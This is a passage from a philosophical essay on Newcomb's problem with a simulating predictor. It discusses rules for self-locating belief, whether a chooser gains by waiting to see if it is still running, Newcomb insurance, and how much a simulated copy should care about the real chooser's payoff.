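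Meacham has a matching objection to Elga's approach. If someone may be constantly making copies of you, your credence that they are keeps growing until you are nearly certain. But this growth depends on the copies lasting. When each simulation stops at the choice, a thirder's credence in Tails rises to 2/3 at every choice and returns to 1/2 afterwards. If all ten simulations continued for the rest of the day, there would be eleven choosers in the evening if the coin landed Tails and one if it landed Heads, so the thirder's credence in Tails would be 11/12.

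### Rules for updating self-locating belief

Ordinary conditionalisation can't handle beliefs about the present time. It never lets you give up a certainty, so if you look at a reliable clock at 9:00 and become certain that it is 9:00, you have to remain certain that it is 9:00 at 9:01. An agent has the same problem if it is certain that it hasn't chosen yet and then, after choosing, has to believe that it has. Any account of what the agent should think after the choice therefore needs a rule for updating beliefs as time passes.

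Meacham compares two rules for updating credences. Both start from hypothetical priors, the credences you ought to have if you had no evidence. In *centred conditionalisation*, you give a prior to every position in every possible world, rule out the positions that your present evidence excludes, and scale up the remaining priors by the same factor. Meacham thinks that Elga and Lewis both rely on this rule and disagree only about the priors. By itself, the rule allows your credences to change wildly from one minute to the next, since nothing connects your prior for being somewhere at 9:00 with your prior for being there at 9:01. Its users therefore have to add a continuity principle, and Elga and Lewis add different ones.

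Meacham prefers *compartmentalised conditionalisation*. You first work out your credence in each world, ruling out a world only if your evidence excludes every position in it. Then you divide each world's credence among its remaining positions. In the coin case, the real chooser continues on both Heads and Tails, so continuing excludes neither world. The agent's credence in Tails stays at 1/2, while its credence in being simulated falls from 1/4 to zero. This is the double halfing that Tewolde and colleagues paired with EDT, and it gives the one-boxer a 75% chance of finding the million.

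Meacham's rule and the basic formula give different results when the agent isn't sure that the run has stopped. Suppose the predictor always runs 1,000 simulations, all stopped by a single timer, and there is a 1% chance that the timer is late and they are all still running. Someone who follows Meacham's rule is then only about 1% confident of being simulated. The basic formula gives 91%, because there would be many more choosers if the timer were late. In 1,000 such games, about 10,000 simulated choosers and 1,000 real ones would get past the expected stopping point, so most of those who followed Meacham's rule would wrongly conclude that they were real. If each simulation has its own timer instead, about ten will almost certainly still be running, and Meacham's rule gives about 90%.

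Meacham himself describes another awkward result. In the predictor's case, suppose that on Tails the predictor paints one chooser's room black and the other's white, assigning the colours at random. On Heads it paints the only room black or white at random. If you see a black wall, you can exclude half of the Heads worlds but none of the Tails worlds, because on Tails somebody always sees black. Your credence in Tails rises to 2/3, as it would if the wall were white. When you later find that you have continued, it drops back to 1/2. So a double halfer who sees the colour of the wall has the same credences as a thirder.

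Meacham's rule also gives 1/31 in the June example, although Ackermans uses the example against rules of this sort. Meacham treats ordinary uncertainty about the date as uncertainty about which world you are in, since there is a fact about how long ago you last checked a calendar. Surviving therefore excludes 29 of the 60 possible worlds. The example would count against his rule if someone woke you on all thirty days and wiped your memory each night.

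Schwarz gives the most developed defence of Lewis's answer in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (2025). He asks how Beauty, on Sunday, would want her beliefs to change if she wanted them to be as accurate as possible. If the coin lands Tails, she will have the same new beliefs twice, on Monday and on Tuesday. Adding up the accuracy of both makes 1/3 the best credence in Heads. Schwarz instead takes the average, which makes it 1/2. By the same method, her credence in Heads should be 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, even if she plans for this on Sunday.

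Schwarz's case for averaging comes from an example that is closer to a predictor's copy than Beauty is. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday. While he is asleep, a machine will scan and destroy his body and rebuild it on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands Tails, it will also build a second Fred on another moon, Tuesday. If we add up accuracy instead of averaging it, Fred should wake with a credence of 2/3 in Tails. By similar reasoning, someone undecided about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which people constantly split, would grow more confident of it just by staying alive, which Schwarz finds unacceptable.

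However, Schwarz has to average accuracy only over the beliefs that follow directly from the update. Suppose you will die soon after waking if a coin lands Heads and live a long life if it lands Tails. If you averaged accuracy over your whole future, you would wake up confident of Heads, because being right on waking would count for more in the average over a short life. Schwarz considers this implausible and doesn't claim to have a fully general rule.

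Ackermans shows that even the restricted version can go badly wrong. In his example, adapted here to the predictor, Tails produces a million choosers, and all but two learn at once which chooser they are. On Heads there is only the real one. The method would make an uninformed chooser 99.9998% confident of Heads, although the others' beliefs have nothing to do with its own. He suggests averaging only over choosers who can't tell themselves apart. This still supports Lewisian halfing, though he argues that a further plausible revision undermines it.

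In his main argument against Lewisian halfing, Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. While she is dreaming, she has no evidence about the coin, so her credence in Heads is 1/2. That 1/2 includes the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed Heads, in which case nobody will wake her. When someone does wake her, she can rule this out, so her credence in Heads must fall below 1/2. If she considered the four combinations of day and coin result equally likely while dreaming, it falls to 1/3.

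A predictor could set up the same situation by always starting a copy in a corridor outside the room. On Heads, it stops the copy before it reaches the door. An agent in the corridor gives 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin and chooser. When it walks in and sees the boxes, it can rule out being the copy on Heads and gives 1/3 to each of the other three combinations. In this version, the thirder's starting credence of 1/3 in being simulated comes from updating on having continued.

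A Lewisian halfer can object that an agent who never stood in the corridor should reason differently. Ackermans replies that this means giving up evidentialism, the view that only your evidence limits what you may rationally believe. Schwarz is willing to give it up. He agrees that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports 1/3, but thinks people who may lose information should sometimes depart from their present evidence to stay in line with their earlier beliefs.

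Another view, steadfast halfing, holds that Beauty should wake up certain that it is Monday, because she carries forward her certainty on Sunday that she would next wake on Monday. In the predictor's case, an agent on its way to the room would likewise be certain of being real when it got there, so continuing after the choice would give it no further evidence that it was real. But the simulated agent inherits the same certainty and is wrong. Schwarz rejects steadfast halfing for a similar reason, because it ignores how inaccurate Beauty's beliefs would be on Tuesday.

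Neal's full non-indexical conditioning also returns to 1/2 after the choice. The memories it conditions on now include the journey home, which only the real chooser can remember because the simulation has stopped. These memories therefore have one chance to occur under Tails, the same as under Heads. A human's credence in Tails falls from 2/3 to 1/2, while that of an exactly copied program stays at 1/2 throughout, so the method's odd distinction between humans and programs disappears.

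If an agent's experience continues after the choice, Lewisian halfing is the only one of these views that leaves it less than 50% confident that there was a simulation. That confidence doesn't match the predictor's record, which is a good reason to reject Lewisian halfing. The other views agree about what to believe once it is certain that every simulation has stopped, although they disagree about what to believe at the choice.

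### What continuing can't rule out

An agent is rarely justified in being certain that every simulation has stopped. Suppose it is 80% confident that the predictor stops the simulation at the choice, and thinks that otherwise the simulation covers a whole life. If there is one simulation, the agent's credence in being simulated drops from 1/2 to 1/6 soon after the choice. Decades of further experience don't lower it, because an agent simulated for a whole life would have them too. For its credence to fall to 1%, the agent needs to be about 99% confident that the simulation stops at the choice, and the longer it lives, the more this confidence has to rest on what it knows about the predictor rather than on the time that has passed.

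The agent also assumes that there is a real chooser. Neal mentions, and sets aside, the possibility that the whole scenario is simulated, with no actual participant and no money. He says this would be a serious worry in reality for anyone who knew that the predictor could simulate their thoughts. Someone who runs such a simulation has no real box to fill, so they have less reason to stop it at the choice. Experience that continues after the choice is therefore evidence against being in a simulation that ends there, but it doesn't help the agent tell whether they are the real chooser or someone in a simulation that was always going to run longer.

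The memory of having chosen may be false too. A predictor who wants to know how the agent will spend the money could start the simulation during the agent's bus ride home and give the simulated agent a memory of taking one box. That agent would remember passing a possible stopping point without having done so. If there is one such simulation for every real agent on the bus, an agent who remembers choosing should still assign a probability of about 1/2 to being simulated.

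Even a reliable memory of continuing after one choice is little evidence of being outside a simulation at the next. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation on Monday and has a 99% chance of having stopped it by Tuesday. On Monday evening, the agent is 99% confident of being real. On Tuesday, the predictor scans the real agent again and simulates a second choice. The new simulated agent remembers Monday's choice and the hours that followed, which the real agent did experience. For every real agent choosing on Tuesday, there is now one new simulated agent and, on average, 0.01 left over from Monday. The agent's credence in being simulated is therefore 1.01/2.01, or about 50.2%. Remembering a hundred earlier choices and what followed them would not help, because each new copy would have the same memories.

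## Can an agent gain by waiting to see whether it is still there?

Still being there after one choice doesn't help an agent with the next, but an agent could try to use that evidence partway through a slow choice. Suppose you put your hand on the opaque box in Newcomb's problem and wait. If the predictor stops the simulation when the chooser touches the box, and you are still there a second later, you must be the real chooser. The million is already in the box, because the simulated chooser reached for that box too, so you can safely take the other $1,000 as well.

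### The wait-and-see plan

Whether an agent gains by waiting depends on when the predictor stops the simulation. The table shows what the real chooser receives under three plans, assuming there is one simulation and it behaves exactly like the real chooser.

| Plan | Simulation stops at the first reach | Simulation runs to the last irrevocable act |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
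| Reach for both boxes at once | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Reach for the opaque box, then take the other if still there | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A predictor who ends the simulation when the chooser first reaches for the opaque box forecasts one-boxing and fills the box. If the predictor instead runs the simulation until the last irrevocable act, the simulated chooser pauses, wrongly decides that it must be real, and picks up the second box. The predictor therefore forecasts two-boxing, and the real chooser, who later goes through the same reasoning, finds the opaque box empty.

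Even in the first column, the agent's gain doesn't come from learning that it is still there. The part of the plan for an agent that has been stopped never matters, because a stopped agent does nothing. The plan is just to take the opaque box first and the transparent one second, and it works because the predictor mistakes the first half of the choice for the whole choice.

The same argument applies to any stopping point:

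1. Two agents can behave identically up to the stopping point and differently afterwards.
2. A predictor who relies on what the simulated choosers do before that point must make the same forecast for both.
3. If the predicted choice is still open at that point, the two agents may choose differently, and the forecast is then wrong for one of them.
4. A predictor who is right about every agent must therefore keep the simulation going until the predicted choice is final.

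An agent that has outlived such a simulation has already made the predicted choice. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that if an agent had some internal process that the predictor couldn't forecast, it could defeat the predictor by basing its choice on that process. An agent could likewise defeat the predictor by basing its choice on any part of the decision window that the predictor leaves out.

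Telling the agent that it is real doesn't help either. Suppose a notice in the real room reads, "The simulation is over, and you are the real chooser." The predictor has to put the same notice in the simulated room, where it is false. Otherwise, the predictor will be forecasting how the agent behaves without a notice.

Step 2 assumes that the predictor looks only at behaviour. A predictor who could read intentions might stop the simulation when the agent first reaches for a box, find the plan to take the second box, and leave the opaque box empty. But an agent might not think of taking the second box until it notices that it still exists, so the predictor would find no such plan at the first reach.

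A predictor might also forecast the last act without simulating it. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the agent and the predictor are programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. In one case the agent can search without a time limit, so it can retrace the predictor's shorter search and work out what is in the opaque box. It takes both boxes because that pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The predictor has stronger axioms that let it prove the agent will do this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets only $1,000, even though it knows more than it could learn by waiting. When the agent and the predictor swap search methods, the agent takes one box and gets the million.

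### How sure would the agent have to be?

An agent may not know when its predictor's simulation stops. Suppose the simulation stops at the first reach with probability q and otherwise runs to the last irrevocable act. The wait-and-see plan then pays $1,000 + q × $1,000,000 on average. Taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000 in either case, so waiting is better only if q is above 0.999. If q is 0.99, waiting pays $991,000 on average, $9,000 less than one-boxing.

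A CDT agent that makes no plan and decides only once its hand is on the box gets the same threshold. If there is one simulation, the formula for updating on continuation gives the agent a credence of (1 − q)/(2 − q) in being simulated. Taking the second box adds $1,000 if the agent is real and costs the real chooser $1,000,000 if the agent is simulated. Assuming that a simulated chooser cares about that loss, the agent should take the second box only if being real is more than 1,000 times as likely as being simulated, which again requires q to be above 0.999. The double halfer from the previous section starts taking the second box at slightly too low a value of q, about 0.998.

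The agent can also check the plan against the predictor's record. The forecast is wrong about a wait-and-see agent exactly when the simulation stops too early, so the plan pays only if the predictor is wrong about more than 999 in every 1,000 people who try it. Neal excludes such cases from Newcomb's problem by requiring that, once the agent's choice is given, nothing else it knows, including how its deliberation has gone, should change its confidence in the forecast. An agent with good reason to think waiting will work faces an easier problem than Newcomb's.

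### Time limits and patient predictors

A predictor can't run a simulation forever, and an agent could keep its hand on the opaque box for hours. If the predictor stops after one simulated hour and uses what the agent has done so far as its prediction, an agent that waits two hours can then take the second box as well without losing anything.

The simplest remedy is to give the real agent the same time limit as the simulated one, measured in experienced time. Neal's button and timer for agents who keep changing their minds would do this. The agent has most of ten hours to think before a bell rings with about ten minutes left, and the real choice is never still open after the simulation has stopped.

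The time limit must be long enough for careful thought. Neal mentions a 1998 paper by Schmidt that allows only one minute for the choice. He says that if the paper's argument really needed such a short limit, the paper would refute itself, since it clearly took longer than a minute to write.

A predictor could instead leave the opaque box empty whenever the simulated agent doesn't finish in time, so an agent that stalls past the limit would get at most $1,000. The proof-searching predictors also leave the box empty when they can't prove what the agent will do.

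An agent can also profit by waiting without needing to find out whether it is simulated. The commenter on lsusr's puzzle who proposed opening the second box only if the Yankees won wanted to make money on the game. If the first box is empty, the predictor has foreseen that the agent will open the second, so the agent knows that the Yankees will win and can bet on them. The profit comes from what the predictor knows about baseball.

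Another commenter suggested opening the second box first. The predictor forecasts only whether the agent will open the second box after the first. An agent that reverses the order never does that, so it finds $100 in each box and leaves with $200. The predictor ran the simulation for long enough but asked too narrow a question.

### Noise

If the simulation is imperfect, the two choosers sometimes choose differently. That helps the agent only if the real chooser is the one who takes the second box, and the agent can't arrange this without knowing which chooser it is.

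Cooper and colleagues describe a 75%-accurate predictor who simulates the agent in only half of all games. Against this predictor, one-boxing pays $750,000 on average and two-boxing pays $251,000. A wait-and-see agent averages $751,000 if the simulation stops at the first reach, but $251,000 if it runs to the last irrevocable act. The predictor's errors make the million less certain, but a complete simulation still reveals the agent's plan.

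Neal describes one small exception, in which the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. Suppose every chooser, simulated or real, randomly takes one box with probability *p*. If *p* is slightly below 1, a simulated chooser will occasionally take both boxes, but the other two will almost always outvote it. The real chooser therefore sometimes collects the extra $1,000, and the million is hardly ever missing. The best value of *p* is about 0.99983, so each chooser takes both boxes about once in 6,000 games. On average, the real chooser gets eight cents more than the million it would get by always taking one box.

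Neal admits that a gain of eight cents is underwhelming, but he takes it to refute the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must always make the same choice. With a single simulation there is no gain, because the real chooser loses the million every time the simulated one takes both boxes.

### Simulations with visible flaws

A simulated chooser may be able to tell that it is simulated before it chooses. In a footnote, Neal imagines a simulation accurate enough to be conscious but rough enough for the simulated chooser to notice inconsistencies. The simulated chooser should then take one box, and the real chooser should take both. The real chooser gets $1,001,000, and Neal points out that the predictor in this case can't be very accurate.

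The arithmetic is the same as for waiting. Let d be the chance that a simulated chooser notices a flaw, and suppose that the real chooser never thinks it sees one. An agent that takes both boxes unless it notices a flaw gets $1,000 + d × $1,000,000 on average, which beats one-boxing only if d is above 0.999. False alarms raise this threshold slightly, to 0.9991 if the real chooser mistakes something ordinary for a flaw one time in ten.

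A normal-looking room is therefore a weak reason to take both boxes. Even if nine in ten simulated choosers would notice something wrong, an agent that sees nothing wrong still has a credence of 1/11 that it is simulated, and $1,000 isn't worth a 1/11 chance of losing the million. A longer search should find more flaws, but it helps only if the simulated chooser gets the extra time too. If the predictor stops the simulation early in the search, the simulated chooser never finds the flaw that would have led it to take one box.

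The predictor can respond by hiding the flaws. A commenter on lsusr's puzzle describes a contest in which the simulated chooser tries to find out whether it is real, and the predictor tries to prevent this without otherwise changing the chooser. The predictor might erase a suspicious thought whenever one occurs. But a chooser with edited thoughts is no longer a faithful copy, so its behavior may be a less reliable guide to the real agent's. The commenter adds that the two sides might do better by bargaining than by outwitting each other.

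### A later choice that nobody predicts

An agent who follows the wait-and-see plan tries to postpone part of the predicted choice until the simulation has stopped. By contrast, in the Newcomb insurance problem from Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the agent's bet on whether the predictor was right is a later choice that the predictor doesn't forecast.

In Neal's setup, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor forecast one box and nothing if it forecast two. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

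| Plan | Forecast was one box | Forecast was two boxes | Total if the forecast was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | $125 | −$75 | $125 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet right | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right with probability R, betting that it was right has an expected value of 25R − 75(1 − R), or 100R − 75. This is positive when R is above 75%, whichever boxes the agent took.

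Without a simulation, this causes trouble for CDT. If the forecast is already fixed, then whatever it was, "two boxes, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "one box, bet right", and "one box, bet wrong" pays $50 more than "two boxes, bet right". A CDT agent choosing a complete plan will therefore reject both plans that bet on the predictor being right. But once it has chosen its boxes, it will see that the predictor is probably right and bet accordingly, so it carries out one of the plans it rejected.

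Ahmed uses the case to defend EDT. Critics object that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem could have done better by taking both boxes, but in Newcomb insurance someone who followed CDT could also have done better by choosing differently.

Neal argues that the conflict disappears if the predictor simulates the agent. He assumes that the agent is equally likely to be either chooser and wants the real one to do well. Suppose that you expect the other chooser to take one box and bet that the predictor was right. The real chooser's payoff then depends on your plan as follows:

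| Your plan | If you are real | If you are simulated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | $125 | $125 | $125 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $125 | $100 |
| Two boxes, bet right | $25 | −$75 | −$25 |
| Two boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$75 | $50 |

You have no reason to depart from the plan you expect the other chooser to follow. Philosophers call such a plan ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best after you treat your own choice of it as evidence. Neal finds that none of the other three plans is ratifiable. EDT gives the same answer more directly. Under EDT, you assume that the two choosers will almost certainly do the same thing, compare the four plans' totals for a correct forecast, and choose the plan that yields $125.

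Neal also considers choosing between the plans at random. If the transparent box holds a small sum, one random mixture is stable as well, but it pays less. With $40 in the box, the mixture's expected payoff is $99.50. He still doubts that a simulation could be accurate enough for this problem, because a tiny error could change the choice of an agent who keeps changing its mind.

### If the simulation stops before the bet

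Neal's analysis doesn't depend on his convenient assumption that the simulation continues through the bet. If the simulation ends before the simulated chooser can finish its plan, the real chooser has made the same plan for the same reasons and can carry it out.

The timing of the stop changes what the agent knows when it bets. For the real chooser, the advantage of betting that the predictor was right is 50R − 150(1 − R), or 200R − 150. With R at 0.99, this is $48. If the simulation is still running, the agent has a 1/2 chance of being real, and a simulated bet affects nobody's payoff, so the average advantage is $24. If the simulation has certainly stopped, the agent knows that it is real, and the advantage is $48. In both cases, it should bet that the predictor was right.

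Learning that it is outside the simulation is therefore worth nothing to the agent here. An agent that isn't sure it is real can bet as if it were, because the bet has no effect if the agent is simulated. For a predicted choice, the same knowledge would be worth $1,000, but the agent gets it only after choosing.

This changes if the predictor puts the $100 in the box only for an agent who will take one box and then bet that the predictor was right. The simulated bet then affects the real payoff, and the predictor has to continue the simulation until the bet is final.

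An early stop also raises doubt about whether the agent can rely on a plan that it will be free to reconsider. Neal's test rejects "two boxes, bet right" because "one box, bet wrong" looks better. But an agent that expects to reconsider after choosing its boxes knows that it will bet on the predictor by then, so it can't count on carrying out "bet wrong". It has to compare "two boxes, bet right" with "one box, bet right".

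If the other chooser takes one box, taking one box gives an average of $125 and taking two gives −$25. If the other chooser takes two, the averages are −$25 and $25. Taking one box is therefore better if the agent thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that the other chooser will take one. Without a simulation, the agent would need to think there was more than a 1/2 chance that the forecast was one box. An agent with no initial leaning takes one box, but one that is convinced it will take two can still settle on the plan worth $25. Neal would choose the stable option with the highest expected payoff, which is still "one box, bet right".

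### When the two choices come apart

The choices before and after the stop can conflict if the agent isn't sure there was a simulation. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in 60% of games, always stopping the simulation before the bet, and fills the box at random in the other 40%. The predictor is then right 80% of the time, so betting on it gains $5 on average.

While choosing its boxes, a Lewisian halfer who follows EDT is 60% confident that there is a simulation and 80% confident that the forecast will be right, so it plans to bet on the predictor. When it finds that it has continued, its credence in a simulation falls to 3/7 and in a correct forecast to 5/7, or about 71%. That is below the 75% it needs to bet on the predictor, so it bets that the predictor was wrong. It loses $5 per game on average when it could have gained $5.

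A thirder who follows EDT can have the opposite problem. If the predictor simulates the agent in only 40% of games, it is right 70% of the time, and betting that it was wrong has the higher expected payoff. Before the stop, the thirder gives extra weight to games with two choosers, so it is about 79% confident that the predictor was right and plans to bet on that. After the stop, its confidence is 70%, and it sensibly switches to betting that the predictor was wrong.

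A thirder who follows CDT has no such conflict, because when it plans the bet, it considers only the case in which it is real. A double halfer who follows EDT also avoids the conflict, because continuing doesn't change its confidence that there was a simulation.

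## Why should an agent that may be about to stop care what it chooses?

A simulated chooser who takes one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. If the simulation stops at the choice, that chooser never spends the money or learns that somebody else received it. The causal case for one-boxing works only if the chooser still wants that other person to get the money.

### The causal case for one-boxing

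Suppose one simulation is certain, so the agent has a credence of 1/2 in being each chooser. CDT compares the effects of the agent's own act while holding the other chooser's act fixed:

1. If the agent is real, the contents of the opaque box are already settled. Taking one box instead of two costs it $1,000.
2. If the agent is simulated, taking one box makes the predictor fill the real box. The real chooser gets $1,000,000 more, whichever boxes it takes.
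3. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing.

Neal gives this figure, as do Cooper and colleagues. Neal points out that two-boxing no longer always pays more, because one-boxing is better whenever you are simulated. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the calculation, since your act has the same effect whether or not the other chooser makes the same choice.

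Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. For a nearly perfect predictor, that is twice the causal figure of $499,500. Neal explains that the causal figure is the value of one chooser's act, and there are two choosers. If both take one box instead of two, the real chooser gains 2 × $499,500, or $999,000.

### How much concern is enough?

Step 2 treats the real chooser's million as a gain by the simulated chooser's own standards. Let w be the weight that a simulated chooser gives to the real chooser's money, where 1 means that it values this money as much as it would value its own and 0 means that it doesn't care. Let s be the agent's credence in being simulated, which depends on the rule it uses for self-locating beliefs. One-boxing is better if

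s × w × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which means that w has to be greater than 0.001 × (1 − s)/s. The threshold rises in proportion to the amount in the transparent box:

| Credence in being simulated | Least concern needed, $1,000 in the transparent box | Least concern needed, $400,000 in the transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| 1/4 | 0.003 | 1.2 |

The last two rows give the thirder's and the halfer's credences for the predictor who is right 75% of the time. With $400,000 at stake, the halfer would take only one box if it cared more about the real chooser than about itself, so it takes both boxes even when it cares about the two equally.

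With the usual sums, very little concern is enough. Someone who planned to spend 1% of the money on their children, and values that spending as much as any other, has a w of at least 0.01. The simulated parent remembers real children, who benefit from the real money. In his 2006 paper, Neal mentions an agent who always meant to give the money to a worthy charity. That agent has a w of 1 even if it feels nothing for the real chooser.

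If w is 0, the simulated case drops out of the calculation. One-boxing then loses (1 − s) × $1,000 on average, so CDT again recommends both boxes, however confident the agent is of being simulated. The simulated chooser reasons the same way, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the real chooser gets $1,000. Neal notes that EDT still recommends one box, because an agent who cares only about its own money can decide as if it were real, and taking one box is still evidence that the opaque box is full.

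If the simulation stops at the choice, a simulated chooser has no selfish reason to take either one box or both, because it won't be around to enjoy the money. By taking one box, it can give its counterpart a million dollars without losing anything itself. Its concern for the counterpart has to outweigh only the $1,000 it would lose if it turned out to be real.

### Would it be bizarre not to care?

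Neal finds it unrealistic that a simulated chooser would have no concern for the real one. The simulated chooser has almost the same thoughts as the real chooser and is never sure that it isn't the real chooser, so a lack of sympathy would be "bizarre". In a footnote he doubts that it is even coherent, because it would require an ethics that separates concern for "me" from concern for people who resemble me. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so such an ethics would give me no reason to care about my future self. Since decisions affect only the future, this egoism would undermine itself.

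The appeal to uncertainty is weak. Not knowing which of two people you are gives you a reason to consider both cases, but no reason to care about the other person in either of them. For example, if two patients wake up with amnesia and hear that one of them owns a house, each can hope to be the owner without caring what happens to the other.

A selfish person can also answer the charge of incoherence by saying that their future self matters to them because it will grow out of their present self, not because the two are alike. Tomorrow's self will have the same body, and will remember today because today's experiences left traces in its brain. The simulated chooser has no such connection to the real one, since each comes from the person whom the predictor scanned and not from the other. Neal's footnote is therefore a good objection to selfishness based on resemblance, but not to selfishness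 based on continuity.

Neal's claim that indifference would be bizarre is more convincing as psychology, since few people want money only for themselves. But it fits awkwardly with one of his own conditions for Newcomb's problem, that participants have no interest in what other participants receive. If the real chooser counts as another participant, sympathy changes the problem. Counting the two choosers as one participant needs an argument, and Neal rejects the idea that they are one person who must always choose alike.

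Aaronson more or less takes the shared interest for granted. He writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that to think of Newcomb's problem as involving a free decision at all, we have to imagine two entities that are "tethered together" and "share common interests". *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* is more cautious. Its author assumes that a simulated agent would try to benefit its real counterpart, but admits that the theory may fail here, and adds that anyone designing an agent would want to build in this behaviour.

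Causal reasoning can support the remark about design. Someone who hears about the predictor before the scan can resolve to take one box. The predictor will copy that resolution along with everything else, so the resolution helps cause the million to be in the box. Even a selfish follower of CDT should therefore approve of the resolution before the scan. After the scan, however, a selfish chooser facing the boxes has no causal reason to keep it, and the simulated chooser will see this too.

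### Selfish and altruistic copies

Armstrong points out that identical agents can want different things if their preferences contain a pronoun. Two nationalists may both believe in "my country right or wrong" and still fight on opposite sides. Similarly, two choosers with identical thoughts can each want "everything to me" and disagree about who should get the money.

He separates selfish agents from three unselfish kinds: those that serve an impersonal cause, those that want to maximise the total welfare of everyone they care about, and those that want to maximise the average. The first two unselfish kinds have a w of 1. The third can behave differently when the number of choosers is uncertain, as it is with the 75%-accurate predictor, who simulates the agent only if a coin lands Tails.

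Suppose an averager counts only the choosers in the game. On Tails it divides the real payoff by two, because the simulated chooser gets nothing. A policy of one-boxing then scores $500,000, and two-boxing scores $250,000 plus three quarters of the amount in the transparent box. The averager therefore one-boxes only if the transparent box holds less than $333,333, while an agent who maximises the total one-boxes up to $500,000. Halfing and thirding gave a follower of CDT the same limits.

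Armstrong finds the same pattern in Sleeping Beauty. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. If she maximises the total welfare of her waking selves, she should pay up to £2/3, and if she maximises the average, up to £1/2. A thirder and a halfer, respectively, would be expected to pay the same amounts, so an agent's choices may reflect how it values its copies rather than how likely it thinks Tails is.

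Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong says that even a selfish agent has to value a sufficiently close future version of itself, because otherwise it isn't really making decisions. "Itself" can mean the same continuing body or the same continuing mind, and the choice of definition changes how much the agent values the coupon. On Heads only one of two possible copies exists. An agent that identifies with its body doesn't mind a loss that falls on the other copy in a world where the agent itself was never created, so it will pay up to £2/3. An agent that identifies with its mind will pay only up to £1/2. When both copies exist, neither kind of agent cares about the other copy, so both have a w of 0 if one simulation is certain.

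These agents take both boxes under CDT, but they would take one under Armstrong's own principles. He treats the decisions of identical copies as linked, so he rules out any outcome in which they choose differently. In Newcomb's problem, the real chooser gets $1,000,000 if both copies take one box and $1,000 if both take two. The simulated chooser gets nothing either way, so taking one box is far better for the real chooser and no worse for the simulated one.

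Armstrong acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object that linked reasoning brings in EDT. He answers that any agent, including a causal one, would want other agents and its own future copies to reason this way. That is a good reason to recommend linked reasoning to others, but a selfish chooser who accepts only causal reasons can agree and still take both boxes. Armstrong also doubts that selfishness is a stable idea, since agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so. A person about to be scanned has this motive, because a copy that counted the original as "me" would take one box.

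### Is being stopped the same as dying?

Whether the simulated chooser has a selfish interest in the million may depend on whether it survives as the real chooser. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes a comparable case. A machine on Earth scans your brain and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds you a new body. Aaronson asks whether you would agree to travel like this if you knew that the original left on Earth would get "a quick, painless gunshot to the head".

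If you would refuse because you think survival requires the same continuing body, you should think that a simulated chooser dies when the predictor stops it. It has no human body, but its computation ends. The real chooser is then somebody else, so w depends on how much the simulated chooser cares about other people.

Even if you would agree to go because the person on Mars would have your memories and plans, the simulated chooser may not survive in the same way, because its thinking doesn't cause the real chooser's memories. The person on Mars remembers your life because you lived it. The real chooser hasn't yet entered the room when the simulation stops, and it will later remember thinking about the boxes because it did so itself.

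The simulated chooser is more like a traveller whom the operators leave on Earth for ten minutes after the scan and then shoot. Someone on Mars remembers everything except those ten minutes. The difference is that the real chooser then goes through almost the same ten minutes again. There are therefore at least three answers to the question of survival:

| What survival requires | Does the simulated chooser survive as the real one? | Its selfish interest in the real million |
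|---|---|---|
| The same continuing body or computation | No | None |
| Later memories that its own experiences caused | Only as far as the scan, with the decision window lost | Disputable |
| A later person with matching memories and plans, whatever caused them | Yes, or very nearly | Full |

On the last view, the simulated chooser's next experience is in effect the real chooser's experience of opening a box that contains a million dollars. The simulated chooser can therefore want the money there out of self-interest, without any sympathy for the real chooser. But this view also implies that you would survive your death whenever somebody anywhere happened to have the right memories, even if they had no connection with you. Many people who would use the machine to Mars would think this makes survival too easy.

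An agent that is unsure about personal identity may still have enough concern to take one box. Suppose it gives the last view a 10% chance and would not care about the real chooser if any of the others were true. If it averages over the views, its w is 0.1, which is a hundred times the threshold when it has equal credence in the two roles. The averaging is disputable because it assumes theories of identity can be treated like ordinary uncertain facts.

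Armstrong suggests starting with an agent's preferences and inferring from them a useful concept of identity, which may differ between agents. Starting with preferences seems better for a decision problem. Two simulated choosers could agree on every fact about scans, bodies and memories and still disagree about whether the real chooser's million was worth having. Their disagreement would be about w, and a theory of survival would not settle it unless they already cared about survival as that theory defines it.

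### If the simulated chooser gets paid

If the simulation continues after the choice, even a selfish simulated chooser may have something to gain. Its best choice depends on how the predictor fills the simulated box. The table covers the case where w is 0, the agent is equally likely to be the real or the simulated chooser, and simulated money is worth as much to the simulated chooser as real money is to the real one.

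| What happens in the simulation | What one-boxing gains the simulated chooser | Average gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| It stops at the choice | $0 | −$500 |
| It pays from a box that the predictor filled, or left empty, beforehand | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| It pays according to the choice | $999,000 | $499,000 |

In the second row, the simulated chooser faces the situation that defenders of two-boxing have always described. Continuing the simulation weakens the case for one-boxing here. A chooser with some concern for the real one would now need w above 0.002, instead of 0.001, to favor one-boxing, because it gives up $1,000 whether it is simulated or real.

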